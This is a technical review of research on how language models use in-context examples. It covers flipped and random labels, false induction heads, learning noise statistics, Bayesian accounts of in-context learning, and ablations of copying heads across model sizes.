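In random text, the language prior hardly helps with prediction, so it rarely conflicts with copying. When examples are wrongly labelled, the two favor different answers. If a prompt labels good reviews as negative, copying leads the model to answer "negative" for the next good review, while what it learned in training about that word leads it to answer "positive".

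The first large test suggested that it hardly matters whether the labels are correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave 16 worked examples to six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by no more than 5 points for nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

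This seems to conflict with Olsson and colleagues' looser copying rule. Under that rule, a head should find earlier reviews similar to the new one and copy their labels, so if half of those labels are wrong, half of the copied answers should be wrong too. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. When they used random English words as labels, models that predicted the label directly lost 5 to 16 points.

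Random labels largely cancel out, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Suppose the language prior puts the correct label's logit 2 above the wrong one's, and each of eight similar examples adds 0.3 to the logit of its own label. Eight correct labels increase the lead to 4.4, while eight wrong ones put the wrong label ahead by 0.4. With random labels, the model answers wrongly only if all eight happen to be wrong, a 1 in 256 chance. Copying can therefore reverse the answer when the labels are consistently wrong, yet rarely change it when they are random. Min and colleagues saw a hint of this in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

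### What random labels do to confidence

Accuracy also hides changes in confidence. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises by 0.41 nats but the answer stays the same. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore also measured the log likelihood of the labels. Random labels nearly always lowered it in models that could do the task at all. They suggest that Min and colleagues could have missed this because the earlier study relied on accuracy-type scores, used only 16 examples in most tests (the effect grows with more), and included only one model above 20 billion parameters. Some of its models may also have been close to guessing, so wrong labels could not lower their scores much.

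Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did worse with random labels on all nine tasks, by 0.04 to 0.80 nats. On film reviews, the drop was nearly as large for the smaller versions, at 0.42 nats for 7 billion parameters and 0.41 for 13 billion, against 0.51 for 70 billion. The sizes differed most clearly on three harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On these, random labels made the largest model worse by 0.18 to 0.29 nats and the others by at most 0.06, but the smaller models were hardly better than guessing even with correct labels.

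A model that becomes less confident in this way also assigns a higher likelihood to the random labels. For two equally likely labels, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.69 nats. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label that fits the text has an expected loss of 1.20 nats on random labels, and one that assigns it 0.6 has a loss of 0.71. Kossen and colleagues found that random labels on film reviews made the predictions of Falcon, another family of open models, more evenly spread. This is a small-scale version of giving up the language prior on fresh noise, since the model fits the noise better even though the examples contain no rule worth copying.

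### Flipped and meaningless labels

Consistently wrong labels do not cancel out. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels on six two-label datasets, with 16 examples per label. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped examples scores below 50%.

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, the largest model in OpenAI's InstructGPT series, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. Reversing all its answers would have given 9.7%. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%. The smaller models in each family lost little accuracy and often stayed above 50%, so their answers came mostly from the language prior.

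Size was not the only influence. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance. Wei and colleagues therefore count it as a small model, which makes their claim that the ability appears only in large models partly circular. OpenAI had also not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models. PaLM gives the clearest comparison, since its three versions differ only in size.

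On one dataset, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, even the small models followed flipped labels. Wei and colleagues don't know why. The models may have seen little text that labels sentences as subjective or objective, and so had only a weak prior.

Replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar" removes the conflict with the prior, so the model has to rely on the examples. On film reviews, the smallest InstructGPT model scored 80% and text-curie-001, a medium-sized model, scored 94%. But text-curie-001 followed flipped labels on such reviews 74 percentage points less often than it followed the meaningless ones. A medium-sized model can therefore find similar reviews and copy their labels, but when the labels are flipped, copying doesn't outweigh their familiar meanings.

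For harder tasks, size also affected whether the model could learn the labels at all. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another and the labels were "foo" and "bar", the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it. To copy the right label here, a model has to recognise that two pairs of sentences are alike in their logic rather than their wording.

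Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, also changed how models of the same size responded to altered labels. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than PaLM with meaningless labels, by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters. But no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance with flipped labels. The tuning apparently strengthened both the models' use of examples and their reliance on the labels' usual meanings, the second more than the first.

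When Kossen and colleagues filled the whole context with examples whose labels contradicted the models' prior, even large models' performance levelled off before they fully adopted the new labels.

### The heads that copy false labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for where in the network false examples take effect. They tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters, permuting the labels consistently within each prompt so that every vegetable might be labelled "sport". With 40 examples, GPT-J scored an average of 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. The drop was 15 points with random labels and 12 with a half-and-half mixture of correct and permuted labels.

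On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the permuted label twice as often after 40 examples as it did with none. If the examples had only made its answers more random, its errors would have spread over all the wrong labels.

Halawi and colleagues followed the prediction through the network with the logit lens, which applies the model's final layer to the residual stream partway through to get the prediction at that point. In the early layers of GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and permuted labels. On almost every dataset, the two diverged between layers 13 and 14 of 28, after which accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with permuted ones. Skipping the layers after the 16th therefore raised accuracy with permuted labels from 37% to 48% on average, and lowered accuracy with correct labels by only 1.5 points.

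They then switched off only the attention heads in the late layers, or only the MLPs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 14 datasets.

| Model | Correct labels | Permuted labels | Permuted, late heads off | Permuted, late MLPs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 54.2 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 65.5 | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 61.7 | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

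In GPT-J, switching off the late heads helps nearly as much as skipping the late layers. In the largest of the three models, switching them off does not help at all. The harm from permuted labels does not grow steadily with size either, since the three models lose 12, 28 and 17 points. Halawi and colleagues report that model size did not seem to affect the pattern of early success and late failure, but all of their models are much smaller than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

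To find the heads responsible, they used a toy task of sorting words into animals, plants and sports. They scored each head by its attention to the labels of earlier words in the new word's class, minus its attention to the labels of each other class, averaged over those classes. They call a head a false induction head if it has a high score and also raises the logits of the same-class labels. Such a head follows the looser copying rule, matching words by class instead of by token.

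Switching off the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, closed 39% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels, averaged over the 14 datasets. It lowered accuracy with correct labels by 1.3 points. It closed 31% of the gap with random labels and 15% with half the labels permuted. Switching off five random heads restored little accuracy. The five heads were chosen using only the toy task, so the benefit on other datasets suggests that these heads match classes in general.

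More than half of the gap remained. Other heads may copy false labels too, and setting a head's output to zero can disrupt the layers after it, which would hide some of the benefit.

In another test, the labels for film reviews were "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative". The early layers then did no better than chance when the examples were false, so their correct answers in the original test probably came from the ordinary meaning of the label words. Later heads add the evidence from the examples, and the final answer depends on whether that evidence or the meaning of the label words contributes more.

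### A theory based on hidden features

A different explanation concerns what the model counts as similar. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), Shi, Wei and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and no softmax. Each example has an input x with d uncorrelated features and a label y, which is a weighted sum of those features. The weights differ from prompt to prompt. Given M examples, the model predicts the label of a new input x_q as

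ŷ = (1/M) Σ yᵢ (xᵢᵀ U x_q).

The term in brackets measures how similar example i is to the new input, so the prediction is a sum of the earlier labels weighted by similarity. This is a loose form of copying. The learned matrix U determines which features count towards similarity, and its rank r, the number of independent directions it can use, represents model size.

If feature i has variance λᵢ, with the largest first, and the training prompts have N examples each, the best U of rank r gives the features these weights:

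vᵢ = N / [(N + 1)λᵢ + λ₁ + … + λ_d] for i ≤ r, and vᵢ = 0 for i > r.

A small model therefore uses only the r most variable features. A larger model gives those features exactly the same weights and also uses more features.

When N is large, vᵢ is close to 1/λᵢ. Suppose the labels in a test prompt contain independent errors with mean zero and variance σ². Let S be the variance in the true labels that comes from the features the model uses, and R the variance from the features it ignores. The expected squared error is then approximately

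R + [S + r(S + R + σ²)]/M.

Using more features reduces R but increases r, and r multiplies the effect of the noise. Suppose there are two features with variances 1 and 0.25, and a prompt with 16 examples. The small model uses only the first feature, and the large model uses both. In one task, the label equals the first feature. In the other, it equals the sum of the two features.

| Noise variance σ² | Label is feature 1: small model | Label is feature 1: large model | Label is the sum: small model | Label is the sum: large model |
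|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

When only the first feature matters, the large model does worse than the small one even with clean labels. In 16 examples, the second feature correlates with the labels by chance, and the large model uses this correlation in its predictions. Label noise strengthens such chance correlations. When both features matter, the large model does better until the noise variance reaches 2.5. Shi and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for a two-layer model on a non-linear task, where size is the number of heads.

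In experiments meant to support the theory, flipping labels in the prompt reduced accuracy more in larger Llama models, across sizes from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Another experiment placed an irrelevant sentence next to a film review and measured attention in the final layer. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter version attended to both. The result fits the theory, but it compares only two models, and attention to a sentence does not show that the sentence affected the answer.

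The flipped-label results support the theory less than they appear to, because systematic flipping is not noise with mean zero. The predicted label ŷ is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so if every label changes sign, the prediction does too, whatever the rank of U. In the theory, small and large models therefore follow fully flipped labels equally well, which contradicts the experiments. The language prior keeps real small models from following flipped labels. The theory has no counterpart to this prior, since the task weights in training average zero and so favour neither labelling over its opposite.

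### Stronger copying or more features?

The theory's prediction is itself a weighted copy of earlier labels, so the two explanations differ mainly in what changes with model size. In one, larger models give the copied label more weight relative to the prior, while in the other, they use more features to find similar examples.

The results of text-curie-001 suggest that larger models follow flipped labels more often because they give the examples more weight. That model scored 94% on film reviews with meaningless labels, so it evidently used enough features to match the reviews, yet it rarely followed flipped labels. Adding features would not fix this. Larger models presumably associate "positive" with its usual meaning at least as strongly, so they must weight the examples more heavily to overcome that association.

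Noisy inputs test the features explanation more directly. If larger models take in more irrelevant detail, the noise should hurt them more. Wei and colleagues replaced a share of the words in the prompt with other words from it, using "foo" and "bar" as labels. Small models generally fell to chance when 25–50% of the words were replaced, and large ones usually only at 75–100%. They also took the examples from one collection of film reviews and the questions from another. The smallest InstructGPT model then dropped from 80% to 54%, while text-davinci-001 stayed at 93%.

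Both results go against the simple version of the theory, in which extra features mostly add noise. They don't refute the general idea, because extra features help when they carry information, and a larger model may detect clues in a damaged review that a smaller one misses. An experiment by Kossen and colleagues fits this reading. They asked models to tell which of two people had written a private message, a task no model could have learned in training. All the models did better than chance, and the larger ones did better than the smaller ones, presumably because they picked up subtler features of style.

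So larger models probably both copy more strongly and match more loosely. Yan and colleagues' finding that token reinforcement strengthens with size, especially for separated tokens, also fits this explanation. Halawi and colleagues removed individual heads only from GPT-J, so their ablations show that copying heads matter but cannot show why size matters.

### Flipped labels in newer models

Later experiments weaken the claim that only very large models follow flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of these models on film reviews after eight examples.

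| Model | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 63.0 |

The base Llama model's accuracy falls from 66.4% with four examples to well below chance with eight, a quarter of the number Wei and colleagues used. Instruction tuning again makes a model less likely to follow flipped labels. The three Gemma models show no steady trend with size.

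Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of labels, because the models' "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model, even one that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 to 1.3 billion parameters could learn flipped labels on tasks that depend on the text in the prompt. These included state-space models, which, like LSTMs, have no attention heads. Attention heads are therefore not the only means of following false examples, though models with attention gained the most from additional examples. Flipped labels are still relatively hard to learn. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning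 and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

A prompt can also mislead a model even when every label in it is correct. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", then described a dog. Accuracy on the dogs was at most 12%, compared with 51–86% when the examples were balanced. The gap was widest in the 8-billion-parameter model, but this is poor evidence that size matters. Five of the six models fell to 0% or 1%, so the gap mostly reflects how well each did with balanced examples.

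Liu then drew the labels from five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". Together the five received 42–67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. According to Liu, false induction heads cannot explain this, because there is no single label to copy. But the prompts had the form "barks, fetches sticks: dog", with a colon before every label. Without matching classes, literal copy-and-complete would still raise the probability of whatever followed earlier colons, in this case all five nonsense words.

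Other heads seem able to do the same job as the ones involved. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Liu replaced the outputs of four of the 128 heads with their outputs on a balanced prompt, which restored 88% of the probability that "dog" had lost. But switching off the two heads that contributed most directly to the repeated label did not restore "dog".

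## 2024 to 2026: learning the statistics of the noise

If several different labels have followed earlier colons, a head that copies all of them equally is also estimating how often each one follows a colon. Copying can therefore be a way of learning token statistics, and learning the statistics of the noise is the main alternative explanation of why larger models fit random tokens better. In that explanation, a model infers from the context that the text is noise, stops predicting English and gives each token roughly the probability it has in the noise.

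### Random text with English frequencies

Belrose and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They counted how often each token occurs in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data, and made random sequences of 2,049 tokens by drawing each token independently with those frequencies. These sequences are fresh noise in which common tokens appear more often. For a second set, they drew each token according to how often it follows the previous one in the Pile. They then measured the loss of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 4,096 sequences of each kind, at many points in training.

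The entropy is 2.89 bits per byte for the first kind of noise and 2.04 for the second. If a token averages four bytes, these are about 8.0 and 5.7 nats per token, compared with 10.8 for uniform draws from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

On both kinds of noise, the loss fell, rose and then fell again. It reached a low point between steps 64 and 256 of training, earlier for single-token noise, when the models had learned little about English beyond the frequencies of tokens and pairs. The loss then rose until about step 1,000. By then the models were presumably using longer stretches of English to predict the next token, and the noise contains none. The loss then fell again, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to in-context learning. Retraining the smaller models from different random starting points gave almost the same curves. On noise built from three-token and four-token frequencies,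 the loss never rose, though the three-token curve flattened over the same period.

The evidence for in-context learning comes from the loss at each position, which Belrose and colleagues show only for the 12-billion-parameter model, at six points in training. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position. Later in training, it rose over the first few tokens and then declined along the rest of the sequence. It rises at first because the first token of a noise sequence looks just like the first token of a real text, so the model predicts English for the next few tokens and does badly. Its predictions improve as more noise accumulates in the context. A model that drops its language prior during the passage should produce this curve.

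The timing is some evidence against literal copying as the cause. Niu and colleagues found that the same model learned to copy a repeated random sequence between steps 512 and 1,000. On the pair-based noise, however, its loss began to decline with position only after step 8,000. Something else therefore had to develop before the model made much use of the context here, perhaps a more cautious kind of copying.

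The same timing also fits poorly with Belrose and colleagues' own explanation. On pair-based noise, the second fall in loss started at around step 1,000, long before loss began to decline with position, so in-context learning can't easily account for the first part of that fall. The explanation fits single-token noise better, since some decline with position was visible by step 1,000. Belrose and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

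Late in training, the smaller models got worse again, which widened the gap between them and the larger ones. Belrose and colleagues speculate that all the models learn simple frequency statistics early, but that smaller models may lose them while learning more sophisticated knowledge, whereas larger models have the capacity to keep both. This would explain, without any copying, part of the trend that Xia and colleagues found in OPT.

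The speculation is more plausible for pairs than for single tokens. Storing the frequencies of 50,000 tokens takes 50,000 numbers, which even the 14-million-parameter model has room for, whereas there are 2.5 billion possible pairs. A footnote in the paper reports, consistent with this reading, that loss on single-token noise may have risen slightly late in training for models of all sizes, though for the larger ones the rise was within the margin of error. But the small models might instead have become worse at recognising noise. Curves of loss by position for those models would help settle this, because lost frequencies should raise the loss throughout the sequence, while weaker recognition should raise it mainly after the first few tokens.

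### Heads that count

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied how transformers estimate frequencies from their context. They trained small two-layer transformers on Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The chains had two or three possible tokens. Each training sequence came from a new chain with randomly chosen probabilities, so the model had to estimate the frequencies from that sequence instead of memorising them.

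The models solved the task with the two-head copy-and-complete circuit. If there are several matches and the induction head attends equally to all of them, its output is an average over the tokens that followed them, which gives the share of times each token came next. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. Its predictions came close to the best possible ones.

For a given current token, let N be the number of successors seen so far and cⱼ the number of times token j was the successor. The best estimate of the probability that j comes next is

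(cⱼ + αⱼ) / (N + S).

Here αⱼ works like a count of imaginary earlier observations of j. These counts represent what the predictor expects before seeing any data, and S is their sum. In the main experiments every αⱼ was 1, so S was the number of possible tokens.

Suppose there are three tokens, and the source follows "gate" with "plum" 70% of the time, "rope" 20% and "gate" 10%. The table shows the estimate when the observed counts match these shares exactly.

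| Successors of "gate" seen so far | P("plum") | P("rope") | P("gate") | Loss above the minimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.297 |
| 10 (7, 2 and 1) | 0.615 | 0.231 | 0.154 | 0.018 |
| 100 (70, 20 and 10) | 0.689 | 0.204 | 0.107 | 0.0003 |

Real counts vary by chance, which raises the average excess after 100 observations to about 0.01 nats. Counting still does far better than strict copying. A head that puts a weight of 0.9 on the most recent successor and spreads the rest evenly has an excess of 0.80 nats, which is worse than a uniform guess.

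The formula can also be written as the mixture used earlier for copying, with a weight w on the successors seen in the context and 1 − w on the prior:

w = N / (N + S).

In the example S is 3, so w is 0.77 after ten observations and 0.97 after 100. If S is 0.1, w is 0.91 after one observation and the formula becomes copy-and-complete, which is the right choice if a token's successor is nearly always the same. If S is 50,000, as it would be with αⱼ = 1 for every token in a large vocabulary, w is only 0.002 after 100 observations, and the predictor hardly copies. Copying and counting are therefore the same calculation with different assumptions about how reliable repeats are. A model that estimated S from the context could copy more in repeated noise than in fresh noise.

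A simpler head can estimate how often each token occurs by attending to the whole context without matching anything. This is the relevant kind of counting for fresh noise. Like crude copying, it helps when the noise uses only a few hundred tokens but not when the noise is uniform over the whole vocabulary. The model can predict uniform noise well only if its prior already includes it.

Edelman and colleagues also followed how counting develops during training. The models first gave every token equal probability, then used the frequencies of single tokens in the context, and finally used the frequencies of pairs, with a sudden drop in loss. One-layer models never learned to use pairs. Learning single-token frequencies first seems to delay learning pairs, because models learned much faster on chains where single-token frequencies were uninformative. When each token depended on the previous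 two, models with three heads per layer reached nearly the best possible loss, while models with one head per layer only learned to use pairs. So a larger model, with more heads, might be able to count which tokens follow longer matches, which would help it with patterned noise but not with fresh noise.

These results all come from models trained only on Markov chains. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the study assumed unlimited training data and did not test chains from a different distribution. There is some evidence that counting matters in ordinary text too. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) reports that transformers learn artificial languages through heads that match several previous tokens and count what followed. Building such heads into a transformer also lowered its perplexity on real text by 6.7%.

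### Noise as one of many sources

In the alternative account, the model recognises that the text is noise and then matches the frequencies of the noise. Counting explains the matching, while the recognition is usually described in Bayesian terms. The model acts as if each passage came from one of several sources, such as English prose, computer code or junk. It starts with a prior probability for each source. After every token, it multiplies each source's probability by the probability that source gave to the token, then rescales the results to sum to one. Its prediction is the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities.

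Take a model with two sources, English and noise with English token frequencies, and let the prior probability of noise be one in a million. The passage is in fact noise. Assume that the noise source has a loss of 7.6 nats on every token, and that the English source also has 7.6 on the first token, where it has only frequencies to go on, but 12 on every later one. (The 12 is invented.)

| Token | Probability of noise before this token | Loss (nats) |
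|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 7.60 |
| 2 | 0.0001% | 12.00 |
| 3 | 0.008% | 11.99 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 11.57 |
| 5 | 35% | 8.63 |
| 6 | 98% | 7.62 |

The loss rises and then falls, as it did in the largest Pythia model, though Pythia's loss fell more slowly. As in the earlier mixture of English and uniform noise, the extra loss over the whole passage is 13.8 nats, which depends only on the prior. A model that predicts English better would make larger errors on the early tokens, but it would also adapt to the noise sooner, so the total would be about the same.

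Like copy-and-complete, the Bayesian account therefore doesn't predict an effect of model size by itself. Noise raises the loss of an ideal predictor of this kind by the same amount however well it models English. The account can explain the effect only if smaller models fall short of the ideal in some way. They might give noise too low a prior probability, estimate its frequencies poorly or respond too slowly to the evidence.

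Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, put a number on the speed of response. For two sources with prior probabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂, which give each example the probabilities P₁ and P₂, their formula for the probability of the next example after n examples is

[ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn)].

K measures the efficiency of in-context learning. K = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian calculation, while at K = 0.1 the model needs ten examples to learn what an ideal predictor learns from one.

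If the same formula applied to single tokens of noise, differences in K could produce a large effect of model size. In the two-source example, lowering K from 1 to 0.1 raises the total extra loss from 13.8 to about 118 nats. Over 100 tokens, that would raise perplexity from about 2,300 to 6,500.

Arora and colleagues estimated K for models with 3 to 16 layers (22 to 114 million parameters), trained on artificial text from five sources. K was higher when the examples were longer, especially in the larger models. This pattern would help explain why larger models fit noisy contexts better, but the evidence is weak because none of the five sources was noise. The derivation also assumes that all the examples in a prompt are identical, which is closer to repeated noise than to fresh noise.

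The estimated priors were roughly equal for the five sources, which matched the training data. Size made more difference when Arora and colleagues trained the models further on just one source, because the prior shifted towards that source more slowly in the larger models. Some apparent effects of size came from the training. When all the models trained for the same number of steps, the smallest were undertrained, and the differences between sizes looked bigger than when the models used the same amount of computing power.

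The formula's fit to the data is also weak evidence that models are Bayesian. Arora and colleagues compared it with three other curves, including a power law. When they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the examples and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the lowest average error, 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law. When they used the first 10%, the power law was slightly better. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all four curves fitted about equally well. They conclude that Bayesian learning is compatible with what models do, but say they have not proved that models learn this way.

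Riechers and colleagues give a reason to expect near-Bayesian behaviour. If a model predicts its training text as well as possible, and the statistics of that text do not depend on position, its average uncertainty about the next token cannot rise as the context grows. This holds only on average over the training text. The loss on a rare source can rise at first, as it does in the table, and the theory does not cover noise unlike anything in training.

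They also say that copying can help a model recognise the source of a text. In one of their examples, the training text comes from two sources, one about Harry Potter and one about Willy Wonka, and induction heads allow the model to tell them apart by attending back to a name that appeared earlier. Showing that a model has inferred the source therefore doesn't rule out that it used copying heads to do so. But a model can recognise fresh noise without any repeats, because each token is a poor continuation of the ones before it.

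### How far real models fall short

An ideal predictor of uniform noise would give every token the same probability. Hryszko concluded that language models cannot do this, because their predictions stayed about 30% short of the maximum entropy whatever the prompt. The shortfall was 31.4% after an empty prompt and 30.8% after an instruction to be random. At first sight, the models seem to be falling back on token frequencies, since frequencies that follow Zipf's law exactly over a vocabulary of 150,000 have an entropy 31% short of the maximum. Hryszko suggested this comparison but did not carry it out.

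The match is probably a coincidence. Within a single text, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.44. Numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.3 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.46, and only if every number is either 0 or 1. So at nearly every position, the models' predictions must have been either almost uniform or almost certain, and few can have resembled Zipf's law. It is also suspicious that the predictions were almost uniform at most positions, which is another reason to doubt the measurement. The compression results of Delétang and colleagues are also evidence against a fixed floor, since their largest Chinchilla model came within 1% of the limit on random bytes.

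Tests with random languages show more clearly how far models are from the best predictor. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, generated machines with three states. Each machine reads the letters a, b and c, moves between its states by fixed rules, and outputs 0 or 1 after every letter. In one task, the model was given 30 letters and the output after each but the last, which it had to predict. In the other, it was given 30 strings that a machine accepts and had to complete another so that the machine would accept it.

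For comparison, they used simple programs that do a form of copy-and-complete. A 4-gram program for the first task looks for earlier occurrences of the last three symbols and predicts the symbol that most often followed them. If it finds none, it does the same with the last two. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Predictor | Predicting the output | Completing a string |
|---|---|---|
| 3-gram program | 87.0 | 87.0 |
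| 4-gram program | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| 6-gram program | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.5 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 88.3 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 77.9 |

Every language model tested did worse than the 4-gram program on both tasks. *In-Context Language Learning* had found that transformers trained on such languages learn them well, so the architecture is not the cause. Models trained on ordinary text evidently use the statistics of an unfamiliar source less fully than they could. The newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so current models may do better.

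Size made little difference. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no better than the 8-billion one at predicting outputs and slightly worse at completing strings. Accuracy measures only the model's first choice, so a larger model could still have assigned better probabilities. But these results give no sign that larger models are generally better at inferring the statistics of a strange source, and they would have to be for a higher K to explain their advantage on noise in the Bayesian account.

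GPT-5's accuracy also depended on what it was told about the source. When Gupta and colleagues told it that a three-state machine had produced the outputs and let it reason step by step, its accuracy on the first task rose from 83.6% to 96.7%, about the same as the 96.4% of a program that checks every possible machine. On the second task, the same information helped only when they described the machine as a house with three rooms and doors between them, and even then GPT-5 scored 87.5%, below the 4-gram program. On the first task, at least, GPT-5 could use the right hypothesis when given it, but usually did not find it from the examples alone.

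## 2024 to 2026: what happens when the copying heads are removed

A model may use the statistics of its context poorly and still depend on copying. Researchers can measure that dependence by switching off the copying heads and seeing what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues had done this only in small models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, did it in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which have 8 and 20 billion parameters.

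The copying heads were identified with the usual test on repeated random tokens. The outputs of the top 1% or 3% were then replaced with each head's average output on ordinary text. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so 1% is about ten. For comparison, the same was done to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

The tasks used nonsense words as labels. In one task, a sequence of four letters such as "X H X H" was labelled "Foo" if a pair repeated and "Bar" if the letters were random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

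| Task | Model | All heads | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, 10 examples | Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Letters, 10 examples | InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, 2 classes, 10 examples | Llama-3-8B | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, 2 classes, 10 examples | InternLM2-20B | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
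| Word pairs, 4 classes, 20 examples | Llama-3-8B | 78.3 | 55.2 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Word pairs, 4 classes, 20 examples | InternLM2-20B | 77.3 | 67.9 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing ten or so heads lowered Llama's accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, and removing 3% of its heads left it close to guessing on the letter sequences. But the letter sequences are a poor test of the looser copying rule, because "X H X H" is itself a literal repeat, which the model may simply fail to detect without induction heads. The word pairs are a better test, since "grape shark" and "fig panda" share no words. In the two-class version, Crosbie and Shutova also left out any example that shared a word with the question. So heads that pass a test of literal copying also help the model match words by category.

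In another experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads on but stopped each token from attending to whatever had followed similar tokens earlier. In most of Llama's tests, this did about as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM2 it did more. They conclude that the heads work mainly by matching and copying. However, every label in these prompts follows a colon, so at the final colon the block hid all the labels, right and wrong. The result shows that the heads need to attend to the labels, but it doesn't show how they select among them.

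The heads also mattered for ordinary classification. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama got better at telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this gain by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews, removing the induction heads made the model do slightly worse with examples than without. Crosbie and Shutova point out that such experiments can show that induction heads matter, but can't rule out that other parts of the model matter too.

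### Do larger models depend on these heads less?

When Crosbie and Shutova removed 1% of heads, the larger model lost less accuracy than the smaller one on most tasks. But the two models come from different families, so the difference may not be due to size.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*. They put eight random tokens in four different orders and repeated each order eight times in a shuffled sequence. A token can have a different successor in each order, so matching only the current token often gives the wrong prediction. Also matching the few tokens before it usually identifies the right order. The task therefore tests literal copying with a longer match and does not involve similarity of meaning.

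The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance when all their induction heads were switched off. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads did little harm to any of the models.

The largest model may have another way to use repeats, or it may have weaker induction heads that the test did not pick out, since larger models usually have more heads that can do the copying. One model out of three is too little evidence to decide between these explanations, but both suggest that copying becomes harder to remove as models grow.

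Saanum and colleagues found another, clearer hint about the effect of model size. They trained simple classifiers to tell, from a head's output, whether the current block of tokens had the same order as the previous one. They did the same for longer sequences in which the blocks themselves came in repeated orders. The classifiers did better on larger models for this higher level of structure. Larger models apparently track longer stretches of context, which should help them with damaged or patterned repeats but not with fresh noise.

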